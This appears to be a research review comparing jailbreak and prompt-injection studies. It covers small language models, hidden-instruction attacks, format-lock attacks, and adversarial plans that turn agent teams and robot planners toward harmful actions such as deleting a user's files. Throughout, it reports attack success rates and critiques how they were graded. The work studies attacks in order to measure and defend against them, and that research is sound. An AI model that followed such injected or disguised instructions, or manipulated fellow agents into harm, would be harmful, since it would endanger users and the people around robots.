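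They expect the trend to hold for other developers' models. Nikolić and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt this, because the tax was about as high for Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters as for the versions with 70 billion and 8 billion.

The disagreement may come from the kinds of attack. Encoding a question preserves all of its content, so a more capable model can recover what a weaker one can't. Rewriting a request may lose or change something that the answer depends on, and then even a more capable model can't recover it. Nikolić and colleagues suspected this problem too, and in some tests they told the rewriting model not to change the question itself. One of those attacks still greatly reduced accuracy, so lost information can't be the whole explanation unless the rewriting model didn't follow that instruction.

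The Llama models also differ less in ability on these tests than their sizes suggest. Without a jailbreak, the 70-billion-parameter version scores 93.9% in school mathematics and the 405-billion version 95.1%, so comparing them can't show much about the effect of greater skill. The 8-billion version is a better contrast because it scores 82.1%, and its similar tax is harder to reconcile with the Claude results.

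The studies also seem to conflict about difficulty, but both findings could be true. Nikolić and colleagues found that the jailbreak tax didn't rise from school mathematics to competition problems. Even school mathematics requires some reasoning, though, whereas Zhu and colleagues compared reasoning with recall. A jailbreak could easily harm reasoning more than recall without harming hard reasoning more than easy reasoning.

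### From reading a hidden instruction to acting on it

An attack that hides its instruction works only if the model can recover that instruction. Schwarz (2025) argues in *Unvalidated Trust* that this creates a paradox of improvement, in which a model that gets better at recovering hidden instructions also becomes more likely to act on them. Schwarz suggests this happens because a safety check may examine only the disguised text. Once the model has worked out what the text means, it treats the result as a legitimate user request, and nothing checks it again.

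Schwarz, an independent researcher, catalogued 41 attack patterns and tested most of them on DeepSeek V3.2-exp, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. He recorded whether a model recovered the hidden meaning and whether it then produced something like an implementation, such as a program. Nobody ran the programs, so a success doesn't show that they would have worked. In several tests, higher rates of recovering the meaning went with higher rates of acting on it.

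Some of that link is inevitable, because a model can't act on an instruction it hasn't found. The paradox holds only if models that do find the instruction act on it more often as they improve. Three models from three developers, with no clear order of ability, aren't enough to establish that.

Two of the tests suggest that a model can work out what an attack asks for without doing it. In one, the models had to proofread a text that contained a hidden instruction. All three recovered the instruction in most of 100 runs, but DeepSeek's model acted on it in 26% of runs, Gemini in 29% and GPT-4o in 3%. In the other, the user asked for surveillance software as if it were an ordinary feature of a harmless project. All three models interpreted the request correctly in all 50 runs, but this time GPT-4o wrote the code in every run, DeepSeek's model in 82% and Gemini in 68%.

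GPT-4o was thus the least likely of the three to act in one test and the most likely in the other, although it usually understood the request in both. Schwarz acknowledges such counterexamples and calls the pattern repeatable but not uniform. Models were protected from an instruction when they failed to understand it, but they didn't always obey when they did.

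## Is there a competence floor for all attacks or only for format-based ones?

GPT-3.5 Turbo couldn't carry out encoded attacks, but role-play attacks worked on it more often than on GPT-4. On current evidence, small models are less vulnerable to attacks whose instructions are hard for them to carry out, whether or not those attacks involve a format. Easy attacks often work better on small models than on larger ones.

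Three possible answers to the question predict different attack success rates (ASRs) for small models. The table assumes a model with poor safety training and fewer than about 3 billion parameters. An attack counts as successful if the model's response contains harmful content.

| Attack | What the model must do | If every attack has a floor | If only formats have one | If only hard attacks have one |
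|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | Understand a question | Low | High | High |
| Role play | Stay in character | Low | High | High, unless the prompt is long and complicated |
| Encoding | Decode the request | Low | High | Low |
| Multi-turn pressure | Keep track of a conversation | Low | High | Low or middling |
| Format demand | Fill in a form | Low | Low | High for simple forms, low for puzzles |

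The assumption of poor safety training matters because a small model that refuses reliably would have low attack success rates under all three answers. A low rate shows a competence floor only if the attacks failed because the model couldn't follow them, rather than because it refused.

### Fifty-nine small models

*Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* is the broadest test so far. It tested 59 models with between 135 million and 5 billion parameters on 70 harmful questions, asked both plainly and through eleven kinds of attack. A classifier judged whether each answer was harmful. More than a third of the models gave harmful answers to over half of the plain requests, so a model can be weak and still answer harmful questions.

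The next table shows success rates for four families, including a 12-billion-parameter model that the researchers added for comparison. The refined templates come from a program that repeatedly alters hand-written jailbreaks to suit the model. The gradual conversation starts harmlessly and moves towards the harmful request over several turns.

| Model | Parameters | Plain request | Hand-written templates | Refined templates | Gradual conversation |
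|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobiLlama | 0.5 billion | 52.9% | 2.3% | 0.0% | 1.4% |
| MobiLlama | 1 billion | 64.3% | 9.1% | 20.0% | 8.6% |
| SmolLM2 | 135 million | 47.1% | 27.4% | 0.0% | 24.3% |
| SmolLM2 | 1.7 billion | 44.3% | 42.0% | 61.4% | 40.0% |
| Gemma 3 | 270 million | 12.9% | 5.1% | 0.0% | 31.4% |
| Gemma 3 | 1 billion | 22.9% | 41.4% | 87.1% | 44.3% |
| StableLM 2 | 1.6 billion | 75.7% | 59.1% | 65.7% | 45.7% |
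| StableLM 2 | 12 billion | 18.6% | 53.1% | 85.7% | 40.0% |

The smaller MobiLlama gave harmful answers to about half of the plain requests and almost none of the attacks. A model that recognised harm would find the plain requests easiest to refuse, so good judgement can't explain this. The researchers suspected that such models lose track of the request in a complicated prompt, so they had another model rate how relevant each answer was to the harmful request. The model families that best resisted complex attacks had the lowest ratings, and their ratings fell furthest between plain requests and attacks. This is good evidence that the competence floor isn't limited to format-based attacks, because none of the attacks in the table depends on a machine-readable format.

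The larger version of StableLM 2 complied with plain requests only a quarter as often as the smaller one, presumably because it was better at refusing. But refined templates worked on it more often, which is consistent with it also being better at following them. Across all 59 models, size barely correlated with the average attack success rate (0.11) but correlated moderately with the success rate under refined templates (0.44).

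An elaborate attack can still be easy for the target model to understand. In one of the eleven attacks, a second language model keeps rewriting the request until the target answers, but the target only sees ordinary prose. This attack succeeded more than 60% of the time on most of the models, including 61.4% of the time on the 135-million-parameter SmolLM2. However, the small models were almost immune to requests in languages with little training data, because they couldn't understand them.

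These success rates don't measure whether the answers were useful. When the weaker families gave harmful answers, they tended to repeat themselves, and one small TinyLlama model kept listing generic phrases. If an attack counts as successful only when someone could use the harmful answer, even plain requests may have a competence floor, because a model can't supply details it hasn't learned.

An earlier benchmark, *Beyond the Tip of Efficiency* (2025), also found that TinyLlama and MobiLlama did badly on plain requests and better under jailbreaks. But among the small models it tested, the larger ones were generally safer, and this trend was clearer under jailbreaks than on plain requests. The two studies used different models and attacks, and either difference could change the direction of the trend.

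### Comparing sizes within a family

In *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, Pal (2026) sent the same 400 harmful requests to models of different sizes, first plainly and then inside published jailbreak templates. A classifier counted an attempt as successful if the model carried out the request. Pal also recorded replies that were neither a clear refusal nor a clear attempt to comply.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Plain request | With template | Unclear replies, with template |
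|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 | 11.8% | 70.8% | 31.1% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 | 8.8% | 51.2% | 12.3% |
| Qwen2.5 | 72 | 1.8% | 12.6% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 | 16.0% | 65.6% | 24.7% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 | 10.6% | 53.8% | 17.4% |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 | 3.4% | 17.4% | 2.1% |

There is no sign of a floor here, since the smallest models have the highest success rates. But they also gave more unclear replies than the larger models, and the classifier may have counted some of those as successes. If it wrongly counted all of them, the correct rates for Qwen2.5 would be 39.7% at 0.5 billion parameters, 38.9% at 7 billion and 11.2% at 72 billion. The drop from 7 to 72 billion would remain, but the drop from 0.5 to 7 billion would almost disappear.

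Pal, an independent researcher who did this work at a hackathon, names several other possible causes of the trend. The models below 8 billion parameters ran locally at reduced numerical precision, while outside companies hosted the larger ones and may have filtered requests. The Llama models also come from two generations.

The two main studies disagree about how well hand-written templates work on Qwen2.5-0.5B. On plain requests, the model gave harmful answers 12.9% of the time in the 59-model study and 11.8% in Pal's. With templates, the rates were 14.9% and 70.8%. Pal drew on larger template collections that include persuasive and logical wordings as well as role play, and some of these may be much easier for a tiny model to follow. The studies also used different judges. Either way, "templates" is too broad a category to have a single competence floor.

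Three other studies compare sizes:

- *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports average vulnerability of 78.4% at 150 million parameters, 70.3% at 300 million and 49.1% at 1 billion, on 3,212 adversarial prompts. This looks closer to a measure of refusal than of usable harm, so it supports a refusal threshold and can't rule out a competence floor.
- *JailBound* (2026) found the highest success rates in the middle of three families, at 14 billion parameters for Qwen2.5, 9 billion for Qwen3.5 and 12 billion for Gemma. Success would rise and then fall like this if models learned to carry out the attack before they learned to refuse it.
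- *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) adapted its attack to each of 40 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and eventually succeeded on all of them. It needed about 2 rounds on average for the smallest Qwen2.5 and 56 for the largest.

As Wei and colleagues' results also showed, a floor gives little protection against an attacker who keeps trying.

### Format demands

None of these studies isolates format demands, but the Failure-First project tested them with what it calls format-lock attacks, which put a harmful request inside a demand for JSON, code or another fixed format. The project is small, and its results have not been peer reviewed. *The State of Adversarial AI Safety 2026* (Wedd, 2026) describes the project's collection of 135,305 attacks and responses from 231 models, but only a few hundred of these relate to format-lock.

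In Failure-First's main report, a program checked whether the output had the requested form, and a language model judged whether it contained harmful content, fully or in part. The harmful-content percentages exclude answers on which the judge reached no verdict.

| Model | Filled in the format | Harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| Models under 3 billion parameters | 96–100% | 43–63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | not reported | 30.4% (7 of 23) |
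| GPT-5.2 Codex | not reported | 47.4% (9 of 19) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | not reported | 23.8% (5 of 21) |

Elsewhere, Failure-First reports 42.1% (8 of 19) for GPT-5.2 Codex, so one answer must have changed category. The range for the small models comes from only two models in four sets of tests, and Qwen3-1.7B had both the lowest and highest rates. If anything, the small models were more vulnerable, with 37 harmful answers out of 72 (51%) across the four sets, compared with 21 out of 63 (33%) for the three commercial models.

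Failure-First nevertheless says these results show a "capability floor" at about 3 billion parameters. The term here means a refusal threshold, which fits the high success rates on small models.

The small models filled in the format nearly every time. Attacks seem to have failed mostly because the models put nothing harmful in the fields. In a pilot test on Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of the 17 graded answers had the right structure but contained only harmless text. Any competence floor in these data therefore concerns content, and a small model may fall short in the same way on a plain request by answering with useless generalities.

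Some of the harmless answers may have been refusals. Failure-First later found that its automatic check had counted a JSON record as compliance even when a field in the record marked the answer as a refusal. A model that refuses this way has followed the format and avoided the harm, so filling in the format can't count as a successful attack.

The best evidence of a competence floor for format-based attacks comes from a later post, where Failure-First reports full compliance in 39 of 40 attempts on two models with 12 to 14 billion parameters. Attacks would then succeed about half the time on the smallest models and nearly always on mid-sized ones. But Failure-First says Claude Haiku 4.5 graded all the results in the post, even though the figures for the smallest models match earlier ones from a far weaker judge. It also says some models under 3 billion parameters can't reliably produce structured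 output, which conflicts with the rates of 96% to 100%.

Format attacks don't all require the same skill from the model, either. *BreakFun* succeeded every time on two 7-billion-parameter models, but the attack that split a request between the prompt and the schema usually failed on Llama-3-8B, so no single parameter count can be the floor for all format attacks.

### Formats compared with other attacks

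Failure-First also compared success rates across kinds of attack. The numbers of graded attempts are in brackets. "Behavioural" and "volumetric" are its own labels for two smaller groups.

| Kind of attack | Under 4 billion parameters | 24 to 70 billion | 120 billion or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn | 78.2% (55) | not tested | 73.3% (15) |
| Manipulated reasoning | 52.4% (42) | 25.9% (27) | 15.8% (38) |
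| Encoding | 42.9% (28) | 0.0% (24) | 6.7% (45) |
| Role play | 33.3% (12) | 0.0% (12) | 3.8% (26) |
| Behavioural | 14.3% (14) | 0.0% (14) | 16.7% (30) |
| Volumetric | 6.7% (15) | 0.0% (16) | 5.9% (34) |
| Format-lock | 43–63% | not graded | 24–47% |

The original table gives 90.5% for format-lock in the middle column, but that figure comes from a model with about 7 billion parameters, which doesn't belong in that column. The figure also measures only whether the output had the right format. The sizes of the commercial models are guesses because their developers don't publish them.

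Six of the seven rows have their highest success rate in the left-hand column, where a competence floor for all attacks would produce the lowest rates. A refusal threshold fits this pattern much better. Role play is the clearest example, because it requires little skill and its success rate fell from a third on the small models to almost nothing on the largest.

In the table, a tiny model obeys 42.9% of encoded requests, more than we would expect if hard attacks had a competence floor. In Failure-First's *Capability Does Not Imply Safety*, Qwen3-1.7B decoded only 2 of 12 enciphered requests, and the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 produced unrelated or garbled text. GPT-5.2 Codex decoded every cipher and then refused. The encodings in the table include simple letter substitutions that even a small model might read, and some of the successes may be grading errors.

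The multi-turn rate is also hard to interpret because it varies greatly with the model and the attack. Failure-First reports that gradual pressure succeeded 85.0% of the time on the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 and 42.9% on Qwen3-1.7B. In the 59-model study, the gradual conversation succeeded 18.6% of the time on what seems to be the same DeepSeek model and 38.6% on Qwen3-1.7B. The Qwen results are close, but the DeepSeek results differ by 66.4 percentage points.

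The refusal threshold isn't a fixed line at 3 billion parameters either. When Failure-First sorted 3,419 results on all kinds of attack by model size, the rate of full compliance went up and down:

| Parameters | Full compliance |
|---|---|
| Under 2 billion | 36.3% |
| 2 to 3 billion | 18.0% |
| 7 to 12 billion | 35.3% |
| 12 to 30 billion | 18.1% |
| Over 200 billion | 41.7% |

Nearly all the results for models with 2 to 3 billion parameters came from Llama 3.2, which evidently can refuse. Nearly all those for models above 200 billion came from one permissive model, DeepSeek-R1. Failure-First concludes that a developer's investment in safety training matters more than model size, and advises against citing any fixed transition between 3 and 7 billion parameters.

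Very small models may still be bad at refusing. Almost a third of the verdicts on the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 were for answers that were worded as refusals but contained the harmful content.

### How far can these data be trusted?

Failure-First's best-known claim about format-lock is that it raises attack success rates by 3 to 10 times on leading commercial models. Failure-First's *The Format-Lock Paradox* says the two conditions differ only in whether the attacker asks for prose or structured data, but it also lists the caveat that they used different scenarios. Some of the rise could therefore come from easier or less obviously harmful requests.

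The size of the rise also depends on which ordinary attacks provide the baseline. Failure-First gives two:

| Model | Format-lock | Lower baseline | Rise | Higher baseline | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.4% | 3.9% | 7.8 times | 11.4% | 2.7 times |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 47.4% | 8.8% | 5.4 times | 25.0% | 1.9 times |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.8% | 2.3% | 10.3 times | 12.6% | 1.9 times |

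On the higher baseline, format-lock roughly doubles or triples the success rate. Neither baseline gives a range of 3 to 10.

The judge is a bigger problem. It was the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, which was also one of the models under attack. It marked 30.8% of harmless answers as harmful in a separate check, and it failed to reach a verdict on 27% to 37% of format-lock answers. Suppose it catches every harmful answer and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the rest. If the true success rate is $p$, the measured rate is

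$$m = p + f(1-p), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{m-f}{1-f}$$

With $f = 0.308$, the 47.4% for GPT-5.2 Codex becomes 24%, and the 51% for the small models becomes 30%. The rates for Claude and Gemini are already below 30.8%, so false alarms could account for all their apparent successes. The judge may make fewer mistakes on clear refusals than on the answers in that check, so the true rates are probably not zero. But the judge is too unreliable for precise comparisons between models.

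A simple program that looks for signs of compliance did no better. According to Failure-First, it gave rates of 84.2% for GPT-5.2 Codex and 4.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the judge gave 42.1% and 30.4%. Across eight open models, the program's rates ranged from 0% for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma to 92% for Nemotron 30B, and a 1.2-billion-parameter model was at 35%. These rates don't follow model size, but the program's record makes all of them unreliable.

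Failure-First also says that models under 3 billion parameters never refused a format-lock attack in 115 attempts, but its table for the pilot test on Qwen3-1.7B lists two refusals. The 115 attempts evidently include the pilot, since its 25 runs and the next experiment's 90 add up to 115. The project's own data therefore contradict the claim of zero refusals, though two would still be very few.

In a follow-up on four models, Failure-First reports success rates of 70% for a model with 1.2 billion parameters, 80% for OpenAI's o3-mini, 85% for a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and 90% for Llama-3.3-70B. Each model received 20 requests, but six were harmless controls. Only 14 requests were harmful, so the three rates above 70% must include some answers to harmless ones. If all six controls were counted as successes for every model, the rates for the harmful requests would be 57%, 71%, 79%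 and 86%. With only 14 harmful requests per model, these differences could easily be due to chance.

The later post claims that format-lock works on every model Failure-First has tested, and reports a 100% attack success rate on four models with 480 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters. Each was tested on three scenarios, and a model that complied half the time would comply with all three one time in eight.

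Other results from the project contradict the claim. Failure-First found that format-lock succeeded only 2 times out of 11 on the 397-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5, while another family of jailbreaks succeeded 66.7% of the time. The pattern was reversed on Nemotron 30B, where format-lock succeeded 92.0% of the time and the other family 13.3%. Formats are evidently a weak point for some models and not for others, although the two kinds of attack used different harmful content.

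Failure-First publishes corrections. In February 2026 it retracted the inverse-scaling claim, which had rested on seven answers from one model. It says the program that graded those answers had a false-positive rate of 88%. In another post, it withdraws its claim that no defence works against format-lock, after better grading showed the attack's success rate falling from 100% to 0% under two simple defences. That test used only three attempts per defence, which is enough to refute the original claim but not to show that the defences work in general.

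### An experiment that would settle the question

Failure-First proposes two sensible follow-ups. One would give five models 50 harmful requests, phrased both as prose and as format demands. The other would run format-lock attacks on eight models of different sizes. A decisive experiment would combine the two and extend them to the other kinds of attack.

The researchers would need one family of models in perhaps six sizes, from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, all with the same safety training. They would send every model the same harmful requests in five forms: plain, as role play, encoded, spread over several turns, and as a demand for output in a specific format. Each form would need an easy and a hard version. An easy format might be a record with three fields, while a hard one would require the model to piece the request together from scattered parts. Without both versions, the experiment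 couldn't separate the effect of format from that of difficulty.

Every attack would also need a harmless version, with the harmful request replaced by a question that has a known answer, like Wei and colleagues' unicorn question. Accuracy on the harmless versions would measure whether a model can do what that form of attack requires. Running a copy of each model without safety training would provide a second check by showing what the model does when it isn't inclined to refuse.

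Judges who don't know which model they are grading should record separately whether the model understood the request, whether it complied, and whether the content was correct. They should count a refusal written in JSON as a refusal. All the models should run at the same precision and with the same randomness settings.

Fifty requests are probably too few. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 45%, researchers would need about 160 requests in each condition, or somewhat fewer if they compared the same requests across conditions.

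If every attack has a competence floor, the smallest models should fail the harmless twins in all five forms, including plain questions. If only format-based attacks have one, those models should fail the format twins, even the easy ones, and pass the rest. If the floor depends on difficulty, they should pass the easy version of each form and fail the hard one, and the smallest model size that passes should differ between attacks.

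## Are better planners and agents easier to turn to harmful plans?

A chatbot that complies with a harmful request does damage by writing a useful answer. A robot or software agent must also carry out a plan, so an attack succeeds only if the model doesn't refuse and the plan works. The model's skill could therefore matter more for robots and agents than for chatbots.

*Jailbreaking Embodied LLMs via Action-level Manipulation* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a language model usually plans for a robot. The developer gives the model a few worked examples and a list of primitive actions, the smallest movements the robot can execute. Cameras or a simulator supply the positions of nearby objects. The model turns the user's instruction into a series of steps and expresses each step as primitive actions. Software executes these and reports what happened, so the model can plan what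 to do next. To put a cup in front of a plate, for example, a model might plan to grasp the cup, move to a point ten centimetres in front of the plate and open the gripper. A software agent works in much the same way, but its primitive actions are tool calls, such as sending an email or booking a hotel.

Plans often fail for mundane reasons. A model may invent an action that the robot doesn't have, or close the gripper before reaching the object. As Lu, Huang and colleagues found in *POEX*, models from the Vicuna family tended to send a robot arm to the right of an object when it should have gone above it. Harmful plans can fail in the same ways, so

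$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{accepted}) \times P(\text{completed} \mid \text{accepted})$$

Acceptance combines the understanding and compliance factors from earlier sections, and completion is the execution factor. Some researchers use "attack success rate" (ASR) to mean acceptance alone, and others use it to mean the product of acceptance and completion.

### Teams of software agents

Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2025), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors*, argue that more capable agents are more likely to do harm under attack. Their benchmark, BAD-ACTS, has five simulated teams of agents, which plan trips, run personal errands, write financial articles, write code or debate questions. All the agents in a team use the same model, but one has secret instructions to get another agent to do something harmful, such as deleting the user's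 files. Each agent takes a turn as the adversarial agent, and an attack succeeds if at least one of them gets the harmful action done.

ASR here therefore measures completed harmful actions, except in the debates, where the traitor only has to persuade. The tools are simulated, and a program checks how the agents used them. Its results matched a human's in 98 of 100 sampled runs.

The researchers also tried two attacks with fixed wording. One adds an instruction to the user's request, and the other plants it in a tool's output.

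| Model | Traitor in the team | Added to the request | Planted in a tool's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.6% | 52.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 81.7% | 64.1% | 30.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.4% | not reported | not reported |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | not reported | not reported |
| Mistral Nemo | 58.7% | 57.8% | 37.7% |
| Command-R | 48.6% | 35.7% | 14.0% |
| Qwen2.5 | 70.8% | 60.0% | 59.4% |
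| Qwen3 | 40.1% | 40.6% | 37.6% |

Nöther and colleagues had a language model rate the quality of each model's travel plans, articles and code. They report a clear trend that models that do better work are easier to attack, but they show it in a plot and give no correlation coefficient in the text. With only eight models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 to be statistically significant, and a correlation of 0.71 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0 to 0.94. The eight models include three pairs that each share a developer, so they provide less evidence than eight unrelated models would.

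The pairs give the trend some support. Attacks succeeded more often on the larger Llama than on the smaller one, and more often on GPT-4.1 than on GPT-4o mini. Within the five teams, the stronger model had the higher success rate in eight of the ten comparisons. But attacks succeeded far less often on Qwen3, which can reason at length before it answers, than on the older Qwen2.5. In the debates, the traitor succeeded only 13.0% of the time against Qwen3. Nöther and colleagues suggest that strong reasoning makes a model harder to manipulate.

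The traitor runs on the same model as its targets, so a better model may be a more persuasive traitor without being any easier to persuade. Attacks with fixed wording avoid this confound. When the attacker added an instruction to the user's request, the larger Llama was still 12 points more vulnerable than the smaller one, compared with 14 points when a traitor attacked, so the traitor's persuasiveness doesn't explain the whole trend. The trend was much weaker when the instruction came from a tool. The gap was then about 3 points, and the larger model was safer in two of the four teams that use tools.

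The same confound may make Qwen3 look safer than it is. On the team that runs personal errands, the traitor succeeded 20.4% of the time, but an instruction planted in a tool's output succeeded 73.5% of the time. A model that generally resisted manipulation would be unlikely to follow planted instructions so often. The traitor's low success rate may instead mean that Qwen3 played the role badly or refused to play it.

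The attack's success also depended on which agent gave the harmful order. Agents that plan and delegate were the most effective at getting other agents to comply, while specialists such as the weather agent had less success. Nöther and colleagues suggest that this is because orders are expected from a planner but not from a weather agent. If so, the attack exploited the target agents' sensible tendency to consider the sender's role when responding to an order.

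Finally, a team of agents can be made less vulnerable without making its work worse. The researchers added an agent that monitors the team's messages and stops the run if it detects a traitor. This lowered attack success by between 27% (GPT-4.1) and 63% (Mistral Nemo) of its original value, with no significant change in the rated quality of work when there was no traitor.

### Does clumsiness still protect agents?

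An attack on an agent can fail because the agent ignores it or because the agent tries to carry it out and fails. AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark, tests whether injected text can make a tool-using agent take a harmful action. A low success rate on such a test doesn't show which happened. WASP, the 2025 test of browser agents, separates the two by measuring both how often agents start the injected task and how often they finish it.

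A model's lack of skill now offers little protection against attacks that require only a short task. The models in BAD-ACTS completed the harmful action in 40% to 82% of cases when a malicious agent in the same system attacked them, and all of them are much less capable than the best models of 2026. In the INFUSE benchmark, GPT-5 nearly always finished the user's own task even under attack, so it surely could have completed many of the injected tasks that failed. It more likely ignored or rejected those tasks than tried them and failed.

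The multi-step attacks in *Silent Egress* and the biology tasks given to a jailbroken Opus 4.6 suggest that longer tasks still give an agent more chances to go wrong. But that evidence comes from only two models, so we can't safely assume from it that a current agent will fail.

### Robot planners that accept and then fail

*POEX* is the broadest test of robot planners. Lu and colleagues gave 19 language models 126 harmless and 136 harmful instructions for a simulated robot arm, in 25 settings such as kitchens and laboratories. They counted a harmful instruction as accepted if the model produced a harmful plan, even with a warning, and a plan as workable if it would complete the task.

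On average, the models accepted 81% of the harmful instructions and produced workable plans for 42%. The second figure is a share of all the harmful instructions, so about half of the accepted ones led to a workable plan. These are the results for ten of the models:

| Model | Harmless instructions, workable plan | Harmful instructions, accepted | Harmful instructions, workable plan |
|---|---|---|---|
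| Llama 3 8B | 60.3% | 87.5% | 33.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 91.3% | 89.7% | 50.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.7% | 86.8% | 33.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.3% | 91.9% | 61.8% |
| Qwen2 7B | 70.6% | 97.1% | 47.8% |
| Qwen2 72B | 85.7% | 90.4% | 51.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.9% | 94.9% | 68.4% |
| GPT-4o | 91.3% | 94.9% | 44.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 96.0% | 90.4% | 77.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 56.6% | 27.9% |

The larger Llama models accepted only slightly more harmful instructions than the smaller ones but produced far more workable plans, as the factorisation predicts when compliance hardly changes. Skill at planning harmless tasks carried over to harmful ones, which is good evidence for the shared-ability claim. OpenChat-8B was an extreme case in the first version of the study, which Lu and colleagues released in 2024. It accepted 93% of the harmful instructions but produced workable plans for only 18%,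 and for just 10% of the harmless ones.

Lu and colleagues don't calculate correlations, but they can be calculated from the results for the 19 models. Success on harmless tasks correlates at 0.70 with the share of harmful instructions that led to workable plans, and at 0.51 with the share accepted. Without the two Vicuna models and an early Qwen, which produced very few workable harmful plans, the correlation with acceptance drops to 0.26, while the correlation with workable harmful plans only drops to 0.63. Better planners were therefore more dangerous mainly because their plans were workable more often, and only slightly because they accepted more harmful instructions.

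Planning skill doesn't explain all of the failures, though. GPT-4o produced workable plans for 91% of the harmless instructions but for only 47% of the harmful ones it accepted. Lu and colleagues say the two sets of tasks were about equally difficult. They suggest that the models had some awareness of the danger and made more planning mistakes as a result.

The scoring may offer a simpler explanation. A harmful plan with a warning in plain English counted as accepted, but stray English in a plan also counted as a formatting error that made the plan unworkable. Some of what looked like poor planning may therefore have been partial refusal. If so, these errors might persist as models become better planners, but they might disappear if training makes models more willing to comply.

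### The same planners with a safety instruction

Lu and colleagues then repeated the test after telling every model that its plans must not harm people or the environment. Average acceptance fell from 81% to 32%, and the share of harmful instructions that led to workable plans fell from 42% to 17%. For GPT-4 Turbo, the best planner of the 19, that share fell from 77.9% to 10.3%, while its success on harmless tasks stayed at 96%.

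With the safety instruction in place, the correlation between success on harmless tasks and producing workable harmful plans disappeared (about −0.08). Many of the best planners now refused most harmful instructions, but some weaker ones did not. Phi-3-medium still accepted 90% of harmful instructions, and Gemma-2-9B accepted 99%, up from 58% without the safety instruction. The upward trend in the original test therefore depended on how the developer had set up the robot, since a short safety instruction could make a dangerous, skilled planner one of the safer ones.

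With the instruction, most models did about as well as before on harmless tasks, as Lu and colleagues say, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate fell from 85.7% to 39.5% and Llama 3.1 70B's fell from 91.3% to 76.0%.

A determined attacker could also overcome the safety instruction. The researchers built an automated attack designed to produce plans that are both accepted and workable, and tried it on three of the weaker planners with the instruction in place. On average, these models produced workable plans for about 9% of the harmful instructions without the attack and about 50% with it.

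### Attackers can supply the missing skill

Huang and colleagues measured acceptance and completion separately. They first gave 100 openly harmful instructions of four types to Llama-3.1-8B, which controlled an agent in a simulated household. For every type, the model accepted fewer than 55% of the instructions and completed fewer than 30% of those it accepted, so it carried out less than 17% overall.

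Their attack uses a separate language model to turn a harmful aim into an adversarial plan, a series of ordinary-looking physical actions, and checks that the actions are feasible in the robot's surroundings. In tests with 187 instructions and a safety check in place, all eight models tested accepted the plans more than 80% of the time.

Exact figures are available for two of the models. The last column here is the product of the two before it.

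| Model | Attack | Accepted | Completed, if accepted | Completed, of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Plain instruction | 27.4% | 26.4% | 7% |
| Phi-4-14B | Plain instruction | 29.7% | 12.2% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | Adversarial plan, no feasibility check | 88.4% | 41.9% | 37% |
| Phi-4-14B | Adversarial plan, no feasibility check | 95.9% | 19.3% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | Full adversarial plan | 93.2% | 77.6% | 72% |
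| Phi-4-14B | Full adversarial plan | 98.1% | 46.9% | 46% |

GPT-4o accepted slightly fewer of the full adversarial plans than the smaller Phi-4, but it did much more harm because it completed many more of them. It would have had to accept fewer than about 59% of the plans to do no more harm than Phi-4. Huang and colleagues report the same pattern across all eight models. The commercial models completed more of the harmful tasks they accepted than the open ones did, and larger open models completed more than smaller ones.

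The size of the gap is uncertain because Huang and colleagues report completion rates of 77.6% for GPT-4o and 46.9% for Phi-4, but elsewhere say that the rates for all eight models ranged from 60.3% to 74.5%.

The feasibility check multiplied GPT-4o's completion rate by 1.9 and Phi-4's by 2.4. The attacker did some of the planning, so the model needed less skill. Tests that use crude attacks will therefore overstate how well a weak planner's lack of skill protects it from an attacker who has a good planner.

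Even when a model produces a harmful plan, limitations in the rest of the robot can prevent it from succeeding. Completion rates were notably lower in a simulator that requires finer control of the arm. On a real robot arm run by GPT-4o, 18 of 20 adversarial plans got past the safety check and 12 achieved the harmful result, with a toy in place of the person and water in place of dangerous liquids. The researchers gave the model the objects' coordinates, so a robot that had to locate the objects itself would probably fail more often.

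### Or is the planner not competent enough?

So far, more skilled planners have been more dangerous because their harmful plans work. But Huang and colleagues attribute the weakness they exploit to a lack of skill. In their view, a planner accepts an adversarial plan because it doesn't understand well what the actions will do in the physical world. A planner that understood the consequences could foresee the harm and refuse. On this account, competence-danger coupling is wrong to treat skill as the source of the danger.

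This is plausible, but the results don't establish it, because a planner might predict the harm and carry out the plan anyway. A direct test would ask each planner what its plan would do, then check whether those that predicted harm went ahead. The defences tested suggest that examining a plan's actions helps more than examining its language, though most plans were still accepted. A system that checks planned actions against formal safety rules lowered GPT-4o's acceptance rate from 93.2% to 76.5%, while two methods designed to make a chatbot's text safer lowered it only to 86.1% and 88.7%.

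An earlier study, *BADROBOT* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), provides a better comparison. The researchers wrote 277 harmful requests for robots and tried three attacks on five models. One attack makes the model play a character. Another presses it to answer with robot actions. The third rewords the request to describe the physical movements without naming the harm, so it should work best on a planner that doesn't foresee consequences. The table shows how often each model responded with harmful actions.

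| Model | Plain request | Role play | Demand for actions | Reworded request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 24% | 40% | 36% | 58% |
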